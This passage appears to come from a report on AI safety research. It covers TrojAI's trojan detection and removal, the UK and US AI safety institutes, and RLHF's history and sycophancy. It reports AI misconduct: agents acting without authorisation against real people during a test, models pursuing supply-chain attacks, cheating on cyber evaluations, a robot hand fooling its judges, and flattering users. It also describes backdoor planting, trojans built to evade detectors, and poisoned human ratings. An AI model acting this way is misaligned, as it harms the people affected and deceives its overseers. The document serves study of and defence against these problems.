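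Other versions calculate dozens of statistics, such as the largest, smallest and average weights in each layer. Researchers collect these from models they know to be clean or tampered with, then train a second program to tell the two groups apart. This can be very fast, and ICSI's detector checked all the models in a round on PDF malware in about ten minutes. But the method needs many labelled examples, and trojans can be harder to find in larger models because an attacker can spread the change over so many weights that none looks unusual.

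In trigger inversion, the detector searches for a small change to ordinary inputs that makes the model give the same wrong answer to all of them. For an image, it can calculate how the answer would shift if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, adjust the pixels accordingly and repeat. A clean model usually needs a large change before it reads every stop sign as a speed limit sign. If a small patch is enough, the model may well contain a trojan, and the patch may resemble its trigger.

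Text is harder because nothing lies halfway between two words. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts treated an unknown trigger word as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, then gradually concentrated the weight on a few candidates.

The search is slow because the detector may have to consider every possible wrong answer. When TrojAI moved on to models that locate objects in a scene, existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, against a limit of ten minutes. The same university team finished in a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early.

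This work has produced evidence that people can examine. For an outside competition in 2024, TrojAI researchers turned reconstructed triggers into pictures and asked 100 survey participants to identify them. Given eight options, 92 percent correctly identified a clownfish sticker, but only 5 percent identified an elephant-skin texture.

Reese and colleagues report results for both methods in five of the same rounds. The table gives the AUC of ICSI's weight analysis and of the best trigger inversion entry.

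| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Trigger inversion had its clearest lead in object detection, where the average model was more than four times as large as in any other round in the table. On smaller models, the two methods scored about the same. This fits Reese and colleagues' conclusion that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew, although five rounds are weak evidence for a trend. The label is also applied loosely, since it covers a method SRI developed for game-playing agents that measures how strongly each part of the scene influences the agent's decisions and does not reconstruct a trigger.

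### Where the detectors failed

Detectors flagged some models that had no planted trojan. A model trained on images in which cows mostly stand on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector may then report grass as a trigger. Reese and colleagues call such accidental weaknesses natural trojans. These weaknesses caused many false alarms, but finding them is still useful because an attacker could exploit some of them just like planted trojans. The detectors often could not distinguish the two kinds, which a buyer would need to do to know whether a supplier acted in bad faith.

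Detectors also transferred poorly. A method for images needed a great deal of work before it could handle text, and even switching to a different set of images caused problems. When NIST ran detectors from three image rounds on one another's models, one team's entries for the third round also did well on the second, but none did well on the fourth. Later detectors generalised somewhat better. In other tests, many detectors coped with a new model design but were extremely sensitive to details that an attacker chooses, such as how long training lasts. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which suggests that the teams had picked up different clues.

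Some contractors looked for ways to defeat the detectors. One group developed a way to plant trojans that trigger inversion could not find. It made the model's answer change more abruptly as an input approaches the trigger, so the search has no gradient to follow.

Four teams achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00 in the April 2024 round on large language models, but the round was much easier than detecting trojans in practice. Its hidden test set held only 12 models, and each trojan linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response. Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis" that makes traditional detection methods obsolete.

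BAIT, one of the four successful detectors, exploits the fixed response. It tries each item in the model's vocabulary as the first word of a reply, then checks whether the model continues in the same way after many unrelated prompts. In a larger experiment, BAIT averaged 0.98 across 125 models, including three commercial OpenAI models that the researchers had altered through OpenAI's customisation service. But an attacker might make a model write insecure code whenever a conversation turns to a certain subject, which would leave no fixed phrase to reconstruct or fixed response for BAIT to find.

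Trojans that work less reliably can also evade detection. Researchers took the four detectors that had perfect scores and tested them on language models whose triggers worked less than 95 percent of the time. In the worst case, they did about as well as guessing. The same change made little difference in an earlier round with smaller language models, where the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05. The perfect scores therefore show that the teams solved one fairly easy version of the problem.

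### Removing a trojan

Large models are too expensive to discard whenever a trojan is suspected, so IARPA extended TrojAI in 2022 to include trojan removal. The programme scored each repair by multiplying the fraction of the trojan's success that it eliminated by the fraction of the model's normal performance that it preserved. For example, a repair that cuts a trigger's success rate from 95 to 19 percent and lowers accuracy from 90 to 81 percent removes 80 percent of the trojan's success and keeps 90 percent of the accuracy, so it scores 0.72. Clean models were scored only on the fraction of performance preserved.

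On image models, deleting suspicious weights scored 0.52, while SRI's best method scored above 0.9. SRI's method corrects the model's internal signals each time it processes an image, so the trojan stays in the weights and the protection lasts only while the correction is running.

Language models were harder to repair. The best entry on a leaderboard from late 2024 scored 0.52, and triggers still worked about 66 percent of the time after the repair. Another entry reduced that rate to about 41 percent, but its repaired models answered only 25 percent of questions correctly on a four-option multiple-choice exam, no better than guessing.

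Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved. Even when a repair seems to work, the defender cannot be sure, because testing it properly requires the trigger, which a real attacker would not supply.

### Who used TrojAI's results?

IARPA wanted its TrojAI programme to produce software that engineers could easily add to their own systems to catch trojans before deployment. In the closing chapter of their report, Reese and colleagues discuss the programme's commercial and governmental impact mainly by describing the threat from trojans. They urge organisations to test models before using them, trace where the models came from and combine several defences, but they name no agency or company that has adopted a TrojAI detector.

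The programme has been more useful to other researchers. NIST published the training models and opened its leaderboard to teams without a contract. Reese and colleagues say that the datasets have become a standard in AI safety research, but admit that they had hoped to engage outside researchers more than they did. At least one team in DARPA's Explainable AI programme used TrojAI data to test a tool for inspecting poisoned training sets.

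The datasets are probably TrojAI's largest counterfactual contribution too. Other researchers had demonstrated trojans in image models and published an early form of trigger inversion before the contractors began, so work on detection would have continued without IARPA. But few university groups would have trained thousands of models for others to examine.

Reese and colleagues say there are plans to continue the work in other DARPA and IARPA programmes, which they do not name. American intelligence agencies are also becoming more involved in testing commercial models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August, in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, that the National Security Agency has taken a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme.

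### Does military reliability research help with general-purpose AI?

Much of the record supports the sceptical view that these agencies were improving military equipment, which has little bearing on the safety of general-purpose AI. The DARPA programmes worked on taxiing aircraft, undersea vehicles and disguised tanks. In 2021 Gunning and colleagues wrote that the AI apocalypse had faded "from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity". Turek told CSIS in March 2024 that military needs differ from industry's, partly because of access to data and computing power, and doubted that existing methods were certain to lead to human-level intelligence. Even in TrojAI, only 194 of the 19,264 models (about 1 percent) were large language models.

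Assured Autonomy is the hardest of the four programmes to extend to chatbots. Engineers can define safety for a taxiing aircraft in terms of its position, its speed and the distance to obstacles. Nobody has an equally exact definition of harmless behaviour for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject, so engineers have no precise statement to prove. Monitors that trigger a safe fallback are easier to transfer because they can be useful without a proof.

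The case for relevance is strongest for TrojAI, because armies and companies both use components that they did not make and cannot fully check. A business that adapts a published language model also takes on whatever its makers, or anyone who tampered with their data, put into it. Attackers can also poison the human ratings that RLHF depends on. In an experiment that Reese and colleagues review, mislabelling about 5 percent of the ratings was enough to plant a secret phrase that made a model ignore its safety training.

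TrojAI's test team also briefly studied loss of control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for an AI system that behaves well while people can still shut it down and pursues its own aims once they cannot. The team trained agents in simple simulated worlds where a signal represented a human observer and a treacherous turn would earn more reward. No agent learned the behaviour without help, but the team could easily plant it with the methods it used for other trojans.

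A model with a planted trojan and a model that had learned to deceive by itself would both behave well in tests and badly later, but the detectors might not work on both. The weight-based detectors learned from models that the test team had labelled as clean or tampered with, and nobody has a comparable collection of models that became deceptive on their own. Trigger inversion works best when the trigger is small and always the same, whereas a deceptive model might respond to many different signs that it is not being watched.

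Studying a model's internal signals may be more promising. TrojAI researchers examined 40 language models and, for each planted trojan, trained a simple test to recognise when the hidden behaviour was active. The median AUC was 0.993. But training each test required examples of the trigger at work, so the technique could not have found an unknown trojan.

TrojAI's testing procedure is easier to reuse than its detectors. Researchers can plant a hidden behaviour in a general-purpose model, keep it secret from the people building detectors, and count the detectors' mistakes. This works whether the planted behaviour imitates foreign sabotage or a model pursuing its own aims.

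Language models made up a small share of the programme for practical as well as military reasons. Suitable models became available to its researchers only in 2023. NIST ran the official tests on a single machine with six graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, and later replaced them with four newer ones. The test team altered existing language models because training its own would have taken too much computing power. Although IARPA serves some of the world's best-funded intelligence agencies, the largest model in its programme had 9 billion weights, at a time when companies were already building models with hundreds of billions.

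## What do government AI safety institutes add?

NIST, which ran TrojAI's official tests, also houses the US government's institute for testing advanced AI. Britain has a much larger one, the UK AI Security Institute, which says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The two institutes tested unreleased models together in 2024. Since then the British one has grown and begun to publish regularly, while the American one has lost staff and stopped publishing its research.

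Government AI safety institutes can test models, fund outside research, and develop methods that others use. An institute may do one of these well and the others badly. For example, thorough secret testing might help a government respond to a dangerous model but give researchers nothing to build on.

### Budgets and names

The British institute had £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and employs more than 100 technical staff. Its staff grew from dozens to hundreds in two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. The spending plans of its parent department, DSIT (2025), give it £60 million a year until 2029/30 to maintain its existing work. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises an additional £120 million. If the Treasury spreads this evenly over the three years from 2027/28, the institute will have about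 £100 million a year.

The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The government hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

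The centre was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

A bill in Congress would establish the centre in law and change its name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The science committee of the House of Representatives approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, although Congress would still have to provide the money in separate spending laws. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said this was not enough and proposed $100 million, then withdrew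 the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

These budgets weaken the argument from resources. The United States has a larger economy than Britain and most of the leading frontier developers, yet it spends far less on its institute. The British institute's £60 million (about $80 million) is only a quarter of what DARPA planned to spend on core AI research in fiscal 2025, though not all of that money is for safety.

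### What the British tests have found

Developers voluntarily let the British institute test models before release. Its researchers measure how much a model could help with a cyberattack, how well its safeguards prevent misuse, and whether it behaves as its developers intend. In some cyber tests, a model works as an agent on a simulated network and must carry out a long, multi-step attack. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulated attacks.

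Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. Beaumont also describes joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards against biological misuse. The testers found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. The companies' own testers had presumably missed these weaknesses, so finding them sooner was a counterfactual contribution, though someone else might have found them later.

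Funding affects what such tests can show. The institute found that agents solve harder tasks when testers give them more computing power, so a poorly funded institute that stops each attempt early may underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model. The institute also found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities. For example, if a model finds the answer somewhere the testers did not mean it to look, its score is a poor measure of its hacking ability. Checking for cheating takes extra staff time because someone has to examine how the model reached its answer.

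Testing can also cause harm. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The AI Security Institute disclosed the incident and tightened security on its testing systems. In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on. Any harm from such accidents counts against the institute's contribution, but its disclosure may help other testers avoid the same mistake.

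Until December 2025, the AI Security Institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* then gave the public a first overview of two years of testing, including the finding that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. In 2026 the institute regularly published results for named models. It reported, for instance, that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

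### What happened to the American results?

The American centre once published similar work. In late 2024 it and the British institute jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published the results.

In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. In November the Associated Press found that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

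Some of its work still reaches the public through partners. In July 2026 the British institute published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry test it developed with the centre. These publications show that the centre's staff were still doing useful research, but outsiders cannot tell how many American models the centre has tested, how well it tested them, or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

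### The unpublished testing framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, gave the National Security Agency a new role in testing commercial models. The order provides for classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. If a model reaches a secret threshold, the government asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to a group of "trusted partners". The agency's director sets the standards and decides which models meet them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

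Developers take part voluntarily. The order asks them to share previews of powerful new models with the government, CBS News reported in August in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Open-source developers were largely excluded from reviewing the draft. Stan (2026) considers this unfair to smaller competitors in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, but CBS News reported in September that it was still secret.

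The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records. The government released 132 pages in September, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). By early November the White House had refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

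Publishing the framework would not make up for the centre's missing reports, because the framework deals with hacking (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A model could pass all the framework's tests and still help someone make a biological weapon, or work against its users in ways that don't involve hacking.

The government justifies secrecy on national security grounds, since detailed results could show criminals which model to use for a particular attack. Publishing the test questions would also let developers train their models on the answers, so high scores would no longer show real ability. Max Fenkell of Scale AI gave this reason for keeping DualChem's data private.

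Both are good reasons to hide test questions, and sometimes results, but weaker reasons to hide rules such as how a developer can dispute a decision or what happens after a model passes the threshold. Constantin reports that the government classified the tests and thresholds but not the framework, so classification does not explain why the framework remains unpublished. TrojAI's testers kept their test models hidden while publishing their methods and scores. The British institute publishes findings about the cyber abilities of leading models, so it apparently does not consider this too dangerous.

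As a compromise, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that research centres the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the classified tests. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The checks would take extra time and would not inform the public, but they would let people outside the agency look for errors in the standards it wrote.

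### New methods and shared tools

Most of the British institute's own methods are for measuring models or finding their weaknesses. Its best-known tool is Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which it released in 2024. Researchers can use Inspect to give a model a set of tasks, let the model use other software, and have a second model grade the answers. Without such a tool, each team would have to build its own testing system, and differences between those systems could make results hard to compare. Beaumont, the institute's director, says that governments, companies and academics around the world use Inspect and related tools, which is evidence of uptake but not from an independent source.

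The institute also works on AI control, which means preventing an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is working against its users. In one study, researchers tested whether monitoring systems could detect sabotage by AI agents that write software. The institute has released a library, ControlArena, so that others can run similar experiments. In July 2026 it described early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier developers use internally. A university team would need the companies' permission to attack those monitors.

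Other projects continue TrojAI's line of research. The UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, on what Beaumont calls the largest study of backdoor data poisoning so far. The study found that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. The AI Security Institute also compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. It did this with an auditing game, a contest between teams that works much like TrojAI's tests.

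The institute also sometimes studies protections. In October 2026 it assessed whether developers can make open biological models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. The method worked without much damage to the model's other abilities, but the protection did not necessarily last if someone trained the model further, which anyone who downloads an open model can do.

The institute has done more to reveal weaknesses than to fix them, and it seems to think much the same of the whole field. In a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in November 2026, it wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

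DualChem is the American centre's clearest recent contribution to methods. It contains 600 questions about chemistry with both good and bad uses, such as how to synthesise a protein. When Scale tested about 30 leading models, they generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67 percent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. The researchers had expected them to refuse questions with high risks and few benefits, but found no such pattern.

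The government chose chemistry as the subject and brought expertise about the risks, while Scale brought experience in building tests. Counting publications by publisher would credit only Scale. In July 2026, NIST also launched a wider platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The platform could become a valuable shared resource, as TrojAI's datasets did, but only if NIST publishes the grades.

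### The Alignment Project

The British institute pays outsiders to work on problems that its own staff might not solve. It launched its main fund for this, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with more than £15 million (AI Security Institute, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million. It then awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries.

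Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average £450,000, with £27 million shared among 60 projects. Researchers can also receive computing power and advice from the institute's alignment team. The American centre could not afford a similar programme, because £27 million is about $36 million, more than three times its current annual budget.

A second round was due to open in summer 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but this does not appear to have happened. The AI Security Institute later wrote on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

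It is too early to judge the grants by their results. The institute's list of publications up to late October 2026 includes the announcement of the awards but no findings from the funded projects. This is weak evidence of failure, because the researchers had had only eight months and will probably publish through their own universities. Beaumont reports that the institute's grant programmes attracted thousands of proposals in 2025, so many researchers wanted to do work that they could not fund themselves. Some of the winners might have found another donor, however, so the fund deserves only part of the credit for any results.

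### Is company money independent?

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, which is about a fifth of the fund's total and enough for 12 grants of average size. Its gift accounts for nearly half of the fund's growth since the launch. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed, as did charities and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia.

A shared fund can strengthen a company's weak incentive to pay for safety research, because several companies and governments split the cost of a method they may all use. Mia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, gave another reason to contribute, saying that the hardest problems need independent teams testing different assumptions.

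Whether the money counts as government funding depends on who controls it. If OpenAI could choose the projects, the fund would be a company grant programme run under a government's name. The money works much like public funding, whoever supplied it, as long as a public body chooses the projects and OpenAI cannot block them or delay their results. The British institute runs the fund with an advisory board made up mostly of academics. The board also includes a scientist from Google DeepMind, and one of the academics, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. These links are a good reason to publish how the fund chooses projects and handles conflicts of interest, though they do not prove that any company influenced the awards.

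OpenAI's gift has not stopped the institute from publishing unwelcome findings. In September 2026, seven months after the first awards, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The findings about Mythos 5 were also awkward for Anthropic, another donor.

Access to models probably gives companies more influence than donations do. The institute could replace £5.6 million from its own budget, but only OpenAI can provide OpenAI's next model before release. Access is voluntary, so a company that objected to a critical report could stop cooperating. Britain is also creating a separate AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The lab's researchers may find it harder to criticise those companies if their experiments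 rely on the credits.

Independence from politicians is a separate problem, and both institutes are fairly close to them. In August 2026 the British institute appointed Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser, as its director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's September announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

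Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials recently asked the US centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

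Regular publication makes political interference easier to notice, because outsiders can ask why an expected report is late or has changed. The British institute has this protection and the American centre has largely lost it. The British government also published the institute's letter to Burnham the day after it was written (AI Security Institute, 2026). But the letter's warning supported Burnham's call, on the day of publication, for international action to keep AI under human control. A letter that contradicted the prime minister would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

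## Which safety methods came out of corporate laboratories?

The British institute mostly measures models and looks for their weaknesses. Companies have done more to develop methods for changing how a model behaves or for reading its internal activity. Two of these methods, RLHF and sparse dictionary learning, are old enough to trace from their origins to their present use. RLHF trains a model towards answers that people prefer, and it helped turn language models into products. University researchers had the basic idea years before OpenAI and DeepMind took it up. Sparse dictionary learning is an interpretability method that splits a model's internal activity into many parts that people can try to understand one at a time. A small group outside the large companies published its work on this method a few weeks before Anthropic did.

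### University work on human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Someone has to write the rule that decides what earns reward, which is easy for a video game that keeps score but hard for a task like scrambling an egg, because a robot may satisfy the rule without cooking the egg properly.

By 2012 several university groups were using human judgement in place of a written rule. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin built TAMER, which learned what to reward from a person's feedback on fairly simple tasks. Aaron Wilson and colleagues at Oregon State University developed a method that asked which of two short stretches of behaviour was better, although a computer simulated the human answers in their experiments. In France, Riad Akrour and colleagues used people's preferences to train programs on small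 problems.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) built directly on this work. Of the six researchers, two listed OpenAI as their employer and three listed DeepMind. One of the OpenAI researchers, Amodei, had debated AI safety with Yudkowsky four years earlier. The researchers wrote that their algorithm took the same basic approach as Akrour's, and that they collected comparisons much as Wilson had. They described their contribution as scaling this up. Akrour's programs had dealt with at most four kinds of movement, while theirs controlled simulated robots with dozens and also played Atari games.

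The researchers showed a contractor two video clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the contractor picked the better one in a few seconds. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. The program then trained on the predicted rewards, so people had to judge less than 1 percent of what it did. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Teaching a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a rule, took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

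The Atari results were more mixed. With human feedback, the program never got past the first level of Qbert. In the racing game Enduro, it beat a comparable program trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. When the researchers collected all the feedback at the start rather than throughout training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies went on endlessly.

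Training a program on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the American minimum wage. Many university groups could have paid for hundreds of such runs. The companies' researchers, rather than their money, made the experiment possible, because they knew how to make large reinforcement learning systems work and had time to try something unfashionable. Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He had considered using simulated feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real people from the start.

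### From video games to InstructGPT

Extending the method from games to language required much more from OpenAI. Christiano's first attempt with a language model, in mid-2017, was not promising enough to expand. A larger team finished its first language project in 2019, after building a lot of software for training large models. OpenAI then did further work on summarising text before applying the method to its customers' requests.

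GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, learned to predict the next piece of text on a web page. If someone typed a question, it might continue with more questions, because web pages often list questions together. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that does what users ask.

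OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to some of the prompts in a set of 13,000. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine of the models' answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons and is much quicker than comparing each pair separately.

These pairs trained the reward model, which gives each answer a score, written r. The loss measures how badly the scores fit a contractor's choice, and training tries to make it small:

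loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer at 2.0 and the rejected one at 0.5. The difference of 1.5 gives a probability of about 0.82 that a person would choose the preferred answer, and the loss is about 0.20. If the contractor had chosen the other answer, the probability of that choice would have been 0.18 and the loss about 1.70, so training would have pushed the two scores hard in the opposite direction. Only the difference between the scores affects the probability, as in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

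In the final stage, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts and learned to produce answers with high scores. The reward model is only a rough copy of the contractors' judgement, however, and its scores mean little for text unlike anything they ranked. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty when the model moved far from the version that had learned by imitation:

adjusted reward = r − β × log(new probability of the answer ÷ old probability)

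β sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if β is 0.1 and an answer scoring 3.0 has become 100 times as likely as before, the penalty is about 0.46 and the adjusted reward is 2.54.

In 85 percent of comparisons between models of the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3. This fell to 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. The contractors even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks that required using only the information supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

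The safety results were weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but its answers were more toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for toxic ones. It was no less biased than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

The 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, agreed only about 73 percent of the time. To save money, OpenAI usually had one person judge each comparison. A separate group of contractors who had produced no training data also preferred InstructGPT, by about the same margin. The method therefore did more than reproduce the first group's preferences, although both groups were doing paid work for OpenAI.

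GPT-3 was one of two corporate resources that were decisive at this stage. The final stage of training took less than 2 percent of the computing that OpenAI had already used to train GPT-3, but nobody without access to the model could have done it.

The other was a supply of real customers. Most of the prompts came from people trying out OpenAI's models, and nearly 57 percent of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas. Public datasets concentrated on tasks that a computer could mark, such as classifying a text or answering a factual question. Such tasks made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests. OpenAI also trained versions of GPT-3 on two large public collections of tasks, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to these versions almost 80 percent of the time. A university could also have hired 40 contractors, but it would have had to guess what users would ask for.

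### A safety advance or a better product?

OpenAI also used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. ChatGPT's success strengthened an old complaint that researchers who worried about the dangers of AI had helped companies sell it.

Christiano answered the complaint two months later. He argued that researchers could not make much progress on harder alignment problems until they had put a basic solution such as RLHF into practice and studied how it failed. More ambitious proposals use the same components. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and they too must learn from expensive human judgements.

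The critics mainly argued that RLHF makes AI more useful and so attracts money that speeds up the development of dangerous systems. They also argued that it trains models to stop doing things that look bad, which may hide faults without removing them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, estimated in a discussion of Christiano's essay that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of extra investment. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF because he thought it was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

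Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3, that ChatGPT was much easier for the public to use, and that training it only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He guessed that advanced AI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. These are personal estimates, and no experiment could show which is right.

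In the InstructGPT study, imitation alone produced part of the improvement. Contractors rated the version trained only to imitate above GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had examples to follow, but below the fully trained version. Habryka also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which threatened and insulted some users in early 2023. He thought Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and that the result was commercially unusable. He was guessing about the training as an outsider, so this example is weaker evidence than the contractors' ratings.

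Christiano was sure that someone would have developed RLHF for language models sooner or later. If so, his team deserves less blame for the rush of investment and less credit for making models safer. Habryka doubted that others were close. By his account, Anthropic was the only other company with its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Rediscovery by an unconnected team would have been better evidence that the method was bound to appear.

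RLHF was a safety advance in the sense that it made models better at doing what users intend, which is how the field usually defines alignment. It also solved a commercial problem, since chatbots that ignore instructions lose sales, and this explains much of its uptake. Commercial pressure helps much less in correcting faults that customers like.

### When people prefer the wrong answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model that learns what people approve of. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* warns that this method rewards whatever a person finds convincing, whether or not it is true. It gives the example of a simulated robot hand from OpenAI's early experiments, which learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it looked to the judges as if it was holding the object.

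InstructGPT had milder faults of the same kind. OpenAI had told its contractors to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and the model hedged so much that it sometimes gave several possible answers to a simple question. When asked why it was important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

A more serious side effect is sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) reviews research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people comparing answers choose a flattering one over a correct one surprisingly often. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most earlier evidence was observational and could not show whether the cause was the reward model, the training that followed, or the combination. It proposes that biased comparisons produce a biased reward model, which in turn produces a model that flatters more than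 it did before.

A small bias in people's choices can grow during training. Suppose two answers are equally good, except that one agrees with the user, and people choose the agreeable one 55 percent of the time. The reward model will learn to score the agreeable answer about 0.2 higher. If the language model originally agreed with users half the time, the penalty weight β is 0.1, and training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. The model will then agree with users about 88 percent of the time.

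In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that OpenAI had also disregarded expert testers who noticed something wrong with the model's behaviour.

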